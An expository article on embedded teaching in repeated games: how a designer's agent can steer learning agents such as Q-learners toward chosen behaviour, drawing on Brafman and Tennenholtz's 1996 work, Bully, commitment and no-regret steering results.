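# Embedded teaching in repeated games: how a designer can shape learning agents by playing with them

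## What embedded teaching is

Embedded teaching is a way of shaping a learning agent's behaviour by playing a game with it repeatedly. An agent here is a program or robot that chooses its own actions. The teacher runs a program that a designer wrote. The student learns from its payoffs, which depend partly on the teacher's moves, so the teacher can play in a way that leads the student to favour a behaviour the designer has chosen. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), while studying the wider problem of how to influence agents that somebody else built.

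They illustrate that wider problem with a warehouse. A designer programs some of the robots that use and maintain it, and strangers program the robots that come to fetch equipment. She has set traffic rules and a rule that every tool goes back to its storage area. All goes well until a new designer, under pressure from his employers, builds a robot that ignores the rules. It saves time by not returning tools, and other robots then fail at their tasks. Even if the first designer cannot rewrite the new robot's code, pay it or send it messages, she can still decide how her own robots behave when they meet it.

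Brafman and Tennenholtz call this a partially controlled multi-agent system, in which the designer programs some of the agents and can affect the rest only through them. What she should do depends on how the other agents make decisions. If the stranger works out consequences in advance, knowing that some agents will punish violations may be enough to make him keep his robot within the rules. Brafman and Tennenholtz use the warehouse story to illustrate this case. A robot that learns only from its own payoffs cannot take account of a threat it has never experienced. Embedded teaching means arranging consequences from which such a robot can learn.

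### What the teacher and the student know

The teacher is "embedded" because she shares the student's environment and can take only the actions it allows. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of two mobile robots that cannot communicate directly, only one of which knows the surroundings. That robot can help by blocking the other whenever the other heads the wrong way, but it cannot be sure what the other will do next, or even that its own movements will come out as intended.

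In Brafman and Tennenholtz's formal model, the teacher's program contains a table of the student's payoff for every combination of moves. She also sees the moves they both make. The student starts with no knowledge of the table and perceives only his payoff after each move, although one of the two students in the experiments also observes the teacher's moves and keeps a short memory of them. At the outset, Brafman and Tennenholtz assume very little else about him except that if one action always gives him a higher payoff than the other, he will learn to play it. For simplicity, they give each player two actions and make the outcome depend only on the two choices.

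### The game theory behind it

A game here is a list of players, the actions open to each, and a table of payoffs. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round. The standard textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) uses the example of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

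| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given how the other player behaves. Against a driver who keeps right, the best response is to keep right. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The game in this table has three Nash equilibria. In one both drivers keep left, in another both keep right, and in the third both choose at random.

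When a game is repeated, a player can base its move on what happened earlier, and it can accept a poor payoff now to influence how the other plays later. Theorists score a long sequence of rounds either by the average payoff or by a discounted sum, in which later payoffs count for less. The driving game also shows why it helps to settle in advance who teaches. Either driver could teach the other by sticking to one side, but if both try this and pick different sides, both keep earning zero forever. In a partially controlled system, the designer can make her own agent the teacher, but she cannot stop the other agent from sticking to its own choice.

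An action is dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other player does. The alternative may be a random mixture, as in this part of an example from the same textbook, which shows the row player's payoffs only:

| | L | C |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3 | 0 |
| **M** | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 4 |

Neither U nor D dominates M, because M does better than U in the second column and better than D in the first. But a player who chooses between U and D with a fair coin averages 1.5 in the first column and 2 in the second, which beats M in both. M is therefore never a best response. If a teacher wants the student to play a dominated action, no fixed way of playing she adopts will make it his best choice.

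The security level is the average payoff that a player can guarantee itself however the other behaves. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the row player wins if the faces match:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

In matching pennies, a row player who always shows heads can lose every round, while one who tosses the coin averages zero against any opponent. His security level, the highest average he can guarantee, is therefore zero. In a two-player game, this is also the lowest average the other player can force on him if he responds well. So although a teacher can punish misbehaviour for a while, she cannot keep a student who plays well against her below his security level.

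The last idea is commitment. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains it with this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player does better with U whatever the column player does. The column player foresees this and chooses L, so each gets 1. If the row player instead binds herself to D before he moves, and he can see that she has, his best response becomes R and she gets 2. She does better still by binding herself to play D 51% of the time and U the rest. R still gives him a slightly higher average payoff than L, and she averages 2.49. She can approach 2.5 by moving the mixture closer to even. This limit is her Stackelberg value, the most she can get by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly random, to which the other player best-responds. Conitzer points out that merely saying she will play D would achieve nothing,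 since she would gain by going back on it and he would expect her to.

Against a learner, repetition can replace the binding promise. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, discuss a repeated game in which the row player's payoffs are exactly Conitzer's with one added to each. If she keeps playing her dominated action, even a slightly attentive column player starts to choose the column she prefers. She then gets 3 a round instead of 2, and he gets 2 instead of 1. They conclude that among several agents "one cannot separate learning from teaching", because the others learn from whatever a player does while adapting to them.

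Embedded teaching does not always benefit the student. In the game of chicken described in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook, two players who both yield get 2 each. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both dare, both get nothing. The best plan against an opponent who learns one's strategy and responds to it is to dare every time. The opponent then learns to yield every time, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown judge that he would have been better off never learning anything. "Teaching" therefore describes how the influence works, and whether it helps the student depends on the payoffs and on what the designer wants.

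Knowing the student's payoffs also matters a good deal to the teacher. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies no-regret learners, whose average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight goes to zero. A teacher who knows such a learner's payoffs can secure her Stackelberg value in the long run. If she doesn't know them, then for any method she uses, some no-regret learner will keep her from that value, because she can't learn his payoffs accurately enough. In two examples from the paper, however, some knowledge of his learning rule lets her work out his payoffs and then steer him.

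### The prisoner's dilemma of 1996

Brafman and Tennenholtz did most of their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, which they illustrate with an example. Two agents each earn $10 if either or both of them move an object. Moving it alone takes $20 worth of effort, and moving it together takes $5 worth from each. If both work, each comes out $5 ahead. If only one works, the worker loses $10 and the other gains $10. If both rest, neither gains anything. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by resting, but both would rather work together than rest together.

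The experiments used different numbers with the same structure. Working corresponds to "cooperate" and resting to "defect", and the student's payoffs are these:

| | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Student cooperates** | 10 | −13 |
| **Student defects** | 13 | −6 |

The teacher's task is to get the student to cooperate, and Brafman and Tennenholtz measure her success by the share of moves on which he cooperates. They report similar results for other versions of the dilemma, though the exact rates differ.

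The game is unfavourable to her by every concept above. Defecting earns the student 3 more than cooperating when she cooperates and 7 more when she defects, so cooperation, the behaviour she wants, is dominated. Her payoffs mirror his, so the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect, which earns them −6 each. His security level is also −6, because he can guarantee that much by defecting. Commitment does not help her either, because his best response to any fixed mixture is to defect, which leaves her a Stackelberg value of −6.

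The teacher's remaining option is to make her moves depend on the student's. Game theorists have long known that this can sustain cooperation between players who reason. If both players know which round is the last, they have reason to defect in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the game has no known end and both give enough weight to the future, there are equilibria in which they cooperate because either would be punished later for defecting. But a player in such an equilibrium responds to the other's whole strategy, and the student does not know that the teacher has one. He only receives payoffs and follows a rule for updating on them.

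### How this differs from showing, telling and paying

Most research on how one agent can help another to learn lets the helper communicate with the learner. *Agents Teaching Agents* (Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work and defines an instruction as information that a teacher communicates to speed up learning, in a form the learner can interpret and absorb. Instructions include demonstrations, in which the teacher shows how to do the task and the learner generalises from the example, and advice, in which the teacher tells the learner which action to take in the current situation. In 1996, Brafman and Tennenholtz distinguished their approach from Long-Ji Lin's, which gave learners examples of a task done well, and from Ming Tan's, in which learners shared their experiences. Both of those methods needed some communication or perception beyond the ordinary payoffs.

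The missing channel is only one difference between embedded teaching and instruction in Silva and colleagues' sense, which helps a learner find sooner a behaviour that serves it well in its task. In the prisoner's dilemma, the teacher wants the learner to cooperate, which serves the learner badly against any fixed opponent. A demonstration of cooperation, or a message recommending it, might get the learner to try it, but the learner would then learn from its payoffs to stop, so an embedded teacher has to change which behaviour gives the learner a higher payoff.

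Payments do this directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, study a principal, an outside party who watches a repeated game, sends the players signals and pays them according to their actions. A principal who doesn't know what the players want can learn it in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, and can then steer any no-regret learners to an equilibrium of her choice. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) also combines recommendations with payments, in games where players lack some of the relevant information. In the 1996 table, a bonus of more than 7 for each cooperative move would make cooperation the student's dominant action, which would remove the teaching problem.

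The embedded teacher cannot add to the payoffs in the table. She can only choose a column, and she must do so before she sees the student's move in that round. If she could wait and match his move, cooperation would bring him 10 and defection −6, and he would soon learn to cooperate. Because they move at the same time, she can respond to a defection only in a later round, when he may be doing something else. Whether he connects her response to his earlier defection depends on how he learns.

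### Where the idea came from

Brafman and Tennenholtz took their central distinction, between agents a designer controls and agents she does not, from engineering. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) defines a discrete event system as one that changes state when abrupt events occur, possibly at irregular and unknown times. A computer operating system is an example. The theory divides events into those a supervisor can prevent and those she cannot, and looks for a way to keep the whole system within its specification by controlling the first kind. Brafman and Tennenholtz applied this division to agents instead of events. They saw an advantage in this because a self-interested agent, unlike a physical process, has aims. A designer can assume that it either maximises its expected payoff or learns from its payoffs, and she can exploit either behaviour.

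Control theorists now study learners in a similar way. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) gives conditions under which a controller can steer a well-known family of learning rules through her own strategy alone. Steering several learners is harder because any change in her play affects all of them at once, and the paper gives only sufficient conditions for that case. The 1996 term is also still in use. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) credits it to Brafman and Tennenholtz and studies how many of the agents the designer should control, a question that comes before any teaching.

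Embedded teaching also has roots in psychology. In operant conditioning, an experimenter changes what an animal or a person does by reinforcing some of its actions, and Brafman and Tennenholtz compare the controlled agent, or teacher, to that experimenter. The teacher has somewhat less power, though. An experimenter with a food dispenser can reward the right action as soon as it occurs, which makes her more like Zhang and colleagues' principal, who pays the agents. The teacher can reward and punish only through ordinary moves in the game.

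How much a designer can teach through her moves alone varies. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) separates three things that such results depend on: what the steering player knows, which learner she faces, and what standard she measures her reward against. The type of learner matters so much because each of her moves changes the learner's accumulated experience, and learners with different rules will respond differently to the same move. A strategy that leads one learner to cooperate may leave another defecting permanently. Each method of teaching therefore needs to be examined for what moves alone can teach and to which kind of learner.

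## Which games can be taught by a fixed way of playing

The simplest way to teach is to choose one way of playing and keep to it whatever the student does. The teacher may repeat a single action, or draw her action at random with the same odds in every round. Either way, the student faces an environment that never changes, and a competent learner will come to favour the action with the highest payoff there. Whether she can teach him the action she wants this way depends only on his payoffs, so she can work it out before the first round.

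### Two actions each

Brafman and Tennenholtz sort the games in which each player has two actions by four numbers, the student's payoffs:

| | Teacher plays I | Teacher plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted action** | a | b |
| **Other action** | c | d |

Leaving ties aside, there are four classes. The numbers are the 1996 paper's own examples.

| Class | a, b | c, d | What fixed play achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
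| Wanted action better in both columns | 6, 5 | 1, 2 | Faster learning only |
| Wanted action better in one column | 5, 1 | 2, 6 | The lesson |
| Both payoffs of the other action above both payoffs of the wanted one | 3, −2 | 5, 6 | Nothing |
| c, a, d, b in falling order | 5, −10 | 10, −5 | Nothing |

When the action the teacher wants gives the student a higher payoff in both columns, he will learn it without help, but she can still speed up his learning. In the example, that action's payoff is higher by 5 when she plays I and by 3 when she plays II, so always playing I makes the difference easier for him to notice.

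When the wanted action is better for the student in only one column, the teacher plays that column. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this preemption. In the example, if the teacher always plays I, the student gets 5 from the wanted action and 2 from the other. The teacher need not watch the student's moves or know his learning rule. She can also play the other column now and then. If she plays I with probability q, the wanted action averages 1 + 4q and the other 6 − 4q, so the wanted action remains better as long as q is above 5/8 and the student cannot predict when she will play I.

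Brafman and Tennenholtz call teaching hopeless in the game with payoffs 3, −2, 5 and 6. The student gets at most 3 from the wanted action and at least 5 from the other, so even a teacher who saw his move before choosing hers could not make the wanted action better for him in that round. A student who plans ahead is a partial exception. Suppose the teacher plays I in the first of every four rounds, then plays II for the next three if he took the wanted action and I if he did not. He gets 3 and then 6 in each of the next three rounds if he complies, for a total of 21, but only 5 in each round if he refuses, for a total of 20. He therefore does better by taking the wanted action once every four rounds. No scheme could make a student who plays well take the wanted action in more than a third of the rounds, because his average would then fall below the 5 he can guarantee himself.

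The remaining games all have c > a > d > b, if we swap the names of the teacher's actions where necessary. This is the order of the student's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, and preemption fails because the wanted action is dominated. If the teacher plays I with probability q, the student's average payoff is 15q − 10 from the wanted action and 15q − 5 from the other, so the other action pays 5 more whatever q is.

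The dilemma is still not hopeless, because a is greater than d. Suppose a student averages the payoffs he has received from each action. His estimate can range from −10 to 5 for the wanted action and from −5 to 10 for the other. These ranges overlap, so his ranking depends on which of the teacher's moves usually accompanied each action. In the hopeless game the ranges are −2 to 3 and 5 to 6, so the wanted action ranks lower whatever the history of play. In the dilemma, the wanted action ranks higher if, in more than two thirds of rounds, the teacher plays I when he takes it and II when he doesn't. A teacher with a fixed way of playing cannot produce that pattern, because her moves have no connection with his. She would have to predict his next move or respond to his earlier ones.

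### More actions and random play

With two actions each, a random mixture teaches nothing that a single action could not. With three student actions it can:

| Student's action | Teacher plays I | Teacher plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 3 | 3 |
| **Bet on I** | 5 | 0 |
| **Bet on II** | 0 | 5 |

If the teacher always plays I or always plays II, the student learns to bet on that action. If she tosses a fair coin each round to choose between them, each bet averages 2.5 and Safe becomes his best response. A biased coin also works if it picks I with a probability between 40% and 60%. Outside that range, one of the bets averages more than 3.

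The student must not be able to predict the coin. A teacher who strictly alternates I and II plays each half the time, but a student who remembers her last move can bet correctly and collect 5 every round. Conitzer makes a related point about commitment. Committing to a mixture is different from picking an action at random and then committing to that action, because the other player can see which action was picked and respond to it.

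With different bets, Safe becomes unteachable. Long (2024), in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory*, works through a game in which the row player has these payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6 | 0 |
| **M** | 2 | 5 |
| **D** | 3 | 3 |

D always gives a payoff of 3, as Safe does. It beats U only if the column player chooses L less than half the time, and it beats M only if she chooses L more than two thirds of the time, so it never beats both at once. A row player who plays U one third of the time and M two thirds of the time averages 3⅓ in either column, so that mixture dominates D.

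In general, as in these two examples, an action is a best response to some fixed mixture exactly when no alternative, random or not, strictly dominates it. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls this the Wald–Pearce lemma, after Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1940s and a 1984 paper by David Pearce. The familiar half of the lemma is that a strictly dominated action is never a best response.

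For the other half, imagine a contest over how much the student gains by switching away from the wanted action. He picks what to switch to, possibly at random, to make the gain large, and the teacher picks a mixture of her actions to keep it small. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest upper limit she can guarantee on the gain equals the highest lower limit he can guarantee. If she can hold the gain to zero, he has no profitable switch against her mixture, so the wanted action is a best response. If she can't, he has a single alternative, possibly a random one, that gains against everything she might do and therefore dominates the wanted action.

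An action can be a best response to the teacher's play and still only tie with another action. In a game from Battigalli's lectures, one of the student's actions gives him 4 if the teacher plays left and 0 if she plays right, while another gives him 4 and 1. Nothing strictly dominates the first action, because no alternative gives more than 4 on the left. But it is a best response only if the teacher always plays left, and then the second action does just as well, so the student has no reason to settle on the first. To teach an action, the teacher needs a mixture of her own actions against which it gives the student a strictly higher payoff than any alternative.

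Testing for dominance is easy when the teacher has few actions. Long proves that if any mixture dominates an action, then some dominating mixture uses no more actions than the opponent has. Against a two-action teacher, it is therefore enough to check each rival action and each pair of them. For larger games, Conitzer describes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It finds the teacher's best mixture among those that give the student at least as high an average payoff from the wanted action as from each rival action. If no such mixture exists, fixed play cannot teach the action. A teacher who cares only about the lesson can instead maximise the student's margin of preference for the wanted action. In the Safe game, this gives the fair coin and a margin of 0.5.

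### Why a teacher who mixes needs a margin

A teacher who also cares about her own payoff has a reason to reduce that margin. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all games the leader's best commitment is either a single action to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixture that leaves him indifferent between the response she wants and one that lowers her payoff. They also show that when the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range, that loss is seldom negligible.

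In Conitzer's commitment game, the leader earns 2.49 by playing D 51% of the time. The follower averages 0.51 from the response she wants and 0.49 from the other, a margin of only 0.02. If he switches to the other response, her average falls to 0.49. By playing D 60% of the time, she would earn 2.4 and increase his margin to 0.2. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, found that in almost all games a leader can approach the same payoff whether ties are broken for or against her. Bulinski and colleagues accept this, but point out that the closer she gets to the ideal mixture, the smaller the follower's error has to be to hurt her.

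Learners often make such errors. The simpler of Brafman and Tennenholtz's two students, the blind Q-learner, keeps a payoff estimate for each action and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. In the Safe game, three wins in a row on one bet raise its estimate for that bet from 2.5 to about 3.2, above the 3 it expects from Safe, and it will favour the bet until losses bring the estimate back below 3. This can happen even with a fair coin. A student that adjusted its estimates more slowly would err less, and a no-regret learner would err in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero.

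### Bully

In preemption, the designer already has a lesson to teach. She can instead choose the lesson according to her own payoff, as the strategy Bully does in Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001). For each of its own actions, Bully computes the follower's best response and the payoff Bully would then receive. It plays the action with the highest payoff in every round. Littman and Stone's interest came from radio spectrum auctions in the United States, where bidders may not legally talk to each other and can influence one another only through their bids.

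Littman and Stone ran Bully against two kinds of Q-learner, one with no memory and one that remembers its own previous action. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and they averaged the payoffs from the last 5,000 rounds over 100 repetitions. The learners explored by acting at random a tenth of the time. In all four games, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

| Game | Student's payoffs for cooperating | Student's payoffs for defecting | Bully's action | Bully's average | Average when two learners meet |
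|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | Cooperate | 2.95 | 2.80 to 2.81 |
| Assurance | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | Cooperate | 2.85 | 1.43 to 1.93 |
| Chicken | 3, 1.5 | 3.5, 1 | Defect | about 3.37 | 2.39 to 2.87 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0 | 5, 1 | Defect | 1.20 | 1.16 to 1.20 |

In each pair of payoffs, the first number is for a partner who cooperates and the second for one who defects.

The clearest gain is in the assurance game, where cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. Two learners usually settle on the same action, but it may be either one, and their average payoffs vary widely from run to run. Bully always cooperates, which makes cooperation the learner's best response, and both do well. Bully averages 2.85 rather than 3 entirely because the learner explores. A learner that chooses at random between two actions a tenth of the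 time takes the worse one in 5% of rounds, which leaves Bully with 95% of 3. The same calculation reproduces Bully's results in the other three games, so by the end of each match the learners had adapted to Bully as fully as their exploration allowed.

In chicken, Bully dares every time and does well at the learner's expense. When the learner gives way, Bully gets 3.5 and the learner gets 1.5, which is its security level, the most it can guarantee itself. Mutual cooperation would have given each player 3.

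Bully relies on the other player to adapt, so two Bullies in chicken both defect forever and get 1 each, less than either would earn by giving way. Littman and Stone therefore recommend looking for signs that the other agent is a follower before trying to lead it, and note that it is unclear which role to take against an unknown opponent.

Bully also considers only single actions, so in Conitzer's game it would earn 2 where a mixture earns nearly 2.5, and it could never teach the student to play Safe. Von Stengel and Zamir show that a leader who may commit to mixtures does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. Bully lacks this guarantee, and in matching pennies it loses every round once the other player adapts.

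Mixtures would not have helped in the prisoner's dilemma, where Bully defects. Bully's average of 1.20 exceeds 1 only because the learner sometimes cooperates by accident. Littman and Stone's other strategy, Godfather, bases its next move on what the student has just done. It averaged 2.95 against the learner that remembers its own last action.

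## Steering a learner whose inner state is known

In the prisoner's dilemma, no fixed way of playing makes cooperation the student's best choice, so the teacher has to adapt her moves to his behaviour. If she knows his learning rule, she can work out before each round how likely he is to cooperate and how each of her moves would change his later choices. Choosing her moves is then a standard planning problem. Brafman and Tennenholtz solved it approximately for the simpler of their two students, and he cooperated almost all the time as long as his choices were not too random.

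### The blind Q-learner

This student, the blind Q-learner, cannot see the teacher's moves and does not remember his own. He keeps one number for each action, his estimate of what it pays. After each round he updates the estimate for the action he has just taken and leaves the other unchanged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff

Here α is the learning rate, which Brafman and Tennenholtz set at 0.1. Each estimate is a running average that gives more weight to recent payoffs, since an old payoff loses a tenth of its weight each time the learner takes the same action again.

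He chooses his moves by the Boltzmann rule, which makes an action more likely the higher he rates it but never rules the other one out. If C and D are his estimates for cooperating and defecting, then

chance of cooperating = e^(C/T) / (e^(C/T) + e^(D/T))

where T is the temperature. Only the gap between the estimates matters, and the temperature sets how much. If he rates cooperation 2 points higher, he cooperates 88% of the time at temperature 1 but only 60% of the time at temperature 5.

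Suppose the temperature is 1 and both estimates start at zero, so the learner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If he cooperates and the teacher does too, he receives 10 and his estimate for cooperation rises to 1.0. If he then defects and the teacher does too, he receives −6 and his estimate for defection falls to −0.6. The gap between the estimates is now 1.6, and his chance of cooperating is about 0.83.

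A mismatch between their moves makes him much less likely to cooperate. If she defects in the first round while he cooperates, his payoff of −13 lowers his estimate for cooperation to −1.3 and his chance of cooperating to about 0.21. If she cooperates while he defects, his payoff of 13 raises his estimate for defection to 1.3, and his chance of cooperating also falls to about 0.21. She therefore has to predict his move in each round and match it.

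### Teaching as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of planning under uncertainty. A decision maker observes the current state of a system, collects a reward that depends on it and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that teaching takes this form under three assumptions:

1. The student's next state is a known function of his present state and the two players' moves.
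2. His move is random, with known probabilities that depend only on his present state.
3. The teacher knows his present state.

The blind Q-learner's state is his pair of estimates. His update rule satisfies the first assumption and the Boltzmann rule satisfies the second. The teacher can satisfy the third without looking inside him, by running a copy of his update rule, if she knows his starting estimates and sees both players' moves. If she guesses a starting estimate wrong, the error shrinks by a tenth each time he takes that action, so less than a tenth of it remains after 22 times. But the error persists for an action he avoids, and a wrong learning rate would keep producing new errors.

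In the teacher's decision process, the states are the student's possible states and the actions are her moves. The probability that her move takes him from one state to another is the sum of the probabilities of his moves that, combined with hers, produce that transition. The reward in each state is the expected value to her of his next move. If she values his cooperation at 1 and his defection at 0, the reward is his probability of cooperating.

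From the starting state in the example, her two options lead to four possible states:

| Teacher's move | Student's move | His new estimates (C, D) | His next chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1.0, 0 | 0.73 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 1.3 | 0.21 |
| Defect | Cooperate | −1.3, 0 | 0.21 |
| Defect | Defect | 0, −0.6 | 0.65 |

A teaching policy is any rule for choosing her moves, including one that uses the whole history of play. Brafman and Tennenholtz define its value as

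val(π) = E₀ + γE₁ + γ²E₂ + …

where Eₖ is the expected value of the student's move in round k under policy π. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, because the teacher does not know how many rounds there will be and slightly prefers early success. Their theorem is that the optimal policy of the decision process is the optimal teaching policy. The proof compares two ways of adding up the same quantity. The expected reward k rounds ahead is an average, over the states he might then be in, of the expected value of his move. That average is Eₖ, so the two totals agree term by term. The teacher gains nothing by consulting the history as well, because his state already contains everything that affects his future moves.

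She can find the optimal policy by value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from future rounds. In the example, each of his first moves is equally likely. If she cooperates, his average chance of cooperating in the second round is 0.47, and if she defects it is 0.43, so she should cooperate when planning for one round. Cooperating first is still better when planning for two. Her best second move is then to cooperate in the two states where his chance of cooperating is above one half and to defect in the other two. Value iteration keeps extending the horizon until further rounds hardly change the result.

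The optimal value is also an upper limit on what any other agent can achieve. Whether another agent plans badly, follows a rule of thumb or is itself a learner, it can only choose between the same two moves, so its policy is one that the optimal policy matches or beats. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore treat this value as a property of the learning algorithm, a measure of how far any agent can influence it. The value is specific to a payoff table and a target behaviour, and the same student would give a far lower one in the game that the 1996 paper calls hopeless.

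### Why a dominated action can look better

As in the earlier version of the dilemma, a student who averages only the payoffs he has received can come to prefer cooperation, a dominated action, if the teacher matches his moves often enough. If she matches the same share m of his cooperations and his defections, then with the payoffs used in the experiments, cooperation earns him 23m − 13 on average and defection earns him 13 − 19m. Cooperation therefore earns him more only when m exceeds about 62%.

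The learner would still have received a payoff 3 higher by defecting in every round in which both players cooperated. He never learns this because he sees only the payoff from the action he took. He estimates the payoff from defection using the rounds in which he defected, and in most of those the teacher had expected it and defected too.

A student who sees the payoff of every action cannot make this mistake. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* studies students who keep a running total of what each action would have earned and favour the actions with high totals. In the 1996 dilemma, defection's lead over cooperation grows by 3 whenever the teacher cooperates and by 7 whenever she defects, so she can slow the student's drift towards defection but cannot reverse it.

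The paper proves that a teacher can steer such a student to any mixture of all his actions if and only if two conditions hold. She must have a mixture of all her own actions that leaves him indifferent among his, and her moves must be able to shift his totals relative to each other in every direction. When each player has two actions, both conditions hold exactly when each of the student's actions is better in one column, which is also when preemption works. With more actions, steering him to any such mixture requires more than teaching him one action. In the earlier game with a safe option and two bets, no mixture makes all three actions equally good, but the teacher can still teach him to play Safe by flipping a fair coin.

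Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace the same difference to how fast a learner updates each estimate. If he updates only his estimate for the action he just took, his estimates for neglected actions go out of date. In their model, learners that update all their estimates at the same speed end up playing only undominated actions. A designer could therefore protect a learner from being taught a dominated action by giving him feedback on the actions he did not take. Banchio and Mantegazza propose such feedback for automated markets, where learning programs can otherwise end up keeping prices high.

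### The experiments of 1996

The student's estimates vary continuously, so Brafman and Tennenholtz divided their possible values into about 40,000 states, equivalent to 200 values for each of the two estimates. A Sun workstation of the time took 12 hours to compute a policy. They then ran the policy against the student 100 times at each of several fixed temperatures and averaged his rate of cooperation.

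At temperatures of 1 or below, the learner cooperated on nearly every move. His cooperation rate fell sharply at a temperature of around 2.5. At very high temperatures it should approach one half, because he then chooses almost at random, regardless of what the teacher does. The results were nearly the same over 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rounds, so the policy took effect early and kept working while the teacher continued to use it.

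Because the policy uses a grid, it only approximates the optimum. A teacher can achieve at least as much cooperation as this policy did, and perhaps somewhat more, especially at the temperatures where the policy did less well.

Brafman and Tennenholtz attribute the sharp change to predictability. A more random student is harder to match, so the teacher makes the wrong move more often. The update rule suggests why the effect builds on itself. Suppose the student's estimates have reached 10 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and the teacher is cooperating. At temperature 1 he defects about once in 22,000 rounds, but at temperature 2.5 he defects about once in 56. Each time he defects while she cooperates, he receives 13 and raises his estimate for defection. After five such defections that estimate is about 5.3, and at temperature 2.5 he defects 13% of the time. She could lower the estimate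 by defecting when he does, but he still cooperates in most rounds, so her defections would usually punish cooperation instead.

In the same paper, when the teacher was replaced by another blind Q-learner, the two learners reached about 80% cooperation at low temperatures but never settled on cooperating consistently. The planned policy did better at every temperature. Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis of a slightly different kind of Q-learner offers an explanation for why the two cooperate often but not consistently. While both players cooperate, each comes to rate cooperation highly. Eventually one tries defecting, gets a high payoff and keeps doing it. The other soon defects too, and the payoff from defection falls. By then neither has cooperated for a while, so both still rate cooperation by the payoff it gave when the other cooperated, and they return to it. The cycle then repeats. A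 planning teacher exploits the same out-of-date estimates, but she times her defections to keep the student from entering the cycle.

The 80% figure depends on the version of the dilemma and the learners' parameters. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, observed 95% cooperation between two memoryless Q-learners in another version, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a temperature of only 0.01.

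Brafman and Tennenholtz also tried two rules that need no model of the student's estimates. One is tit-for-tat, in which the teacher repeats the student's last move because a student whose estimates change slowly will probably make the same move again. It was not very successful, because the last move is a poor guide when the student made it at random. Suppose he has been cooperating, with estimates of 10 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and defects once. The teacher still cooperates, so he receives 13. In the next round he cooperates again, but the teacher defects, and he receives −13. The teacher's move fails to match his in both rounds, and the two payoffs shrink the gap between his estimates from 10 to 6.4.

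A more patient rule defects only after the learner has defected twice in a row. In the same example, it does not punish the single defection, and the gap shrinks only to 8.7. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to keep the learner from rating cooperation so low that he would seldom try it again. The patient rule did better than tit-for-tat, and at some temperatures better than a second Q-learner, but they found the results of both rules disappointing overall.

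Designers of learning programs often start with a high temperature and lower it, so that the program explores a lot at first and less later. Brafman and Tennenholtz tested this with a temperature that started at 75 and fell towards 0.5. The temperature dropped below 2.5 after 35 rounds and below 1 after 48. The planned policy was again very successful, and the short random phase at the start did no noticeable harm.

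### Bigger students and other goals

This method becomes impractical once the student remembers even the last pair of moves. Such a student has four possible memories and keeps two estimates for each, so the teacher must track eight estimates as well as the student's current memory. Brafman and Tennenholtz calculated that dividing each estimate as finely as before would give about 10^18 states. The same workstation, which took 12 hours for 40,000 states, would have needed about 34 billion years at that rate. They instead used simpler methods to teach students with memory.

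They also point out that when the teacher cannot work out the student's state at all, the problem becomes a partially observable decision process, in which she has to account for her uncertainty about his state when she plans. In 1996, researchers could solve only very small problems of that kind.

Arslantas and colleagues later gave the approximation a firmer basis. They consider the same kind of student and, like Brafman and Tennenholtz, let the strategic player track the student's estimates by copying his updates. They prove that small differences in these estimates change the value of the best plan only slightly, so a fine enough grid will give a nearly optimal policy. Their bound on the error is proportional to the coarseness of the grid, but it grows as the temperature falls and as the planner gives more weight to the future. At the temperature and discount factor used in their experiments,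 the bound is the coarseness multiplied by nearly 18,000 times the largest payoff, which is too loose to be informative. The better evidence that their grids were fine enough is that the strategic player earned more in every test than a Q-learner did in the same position.

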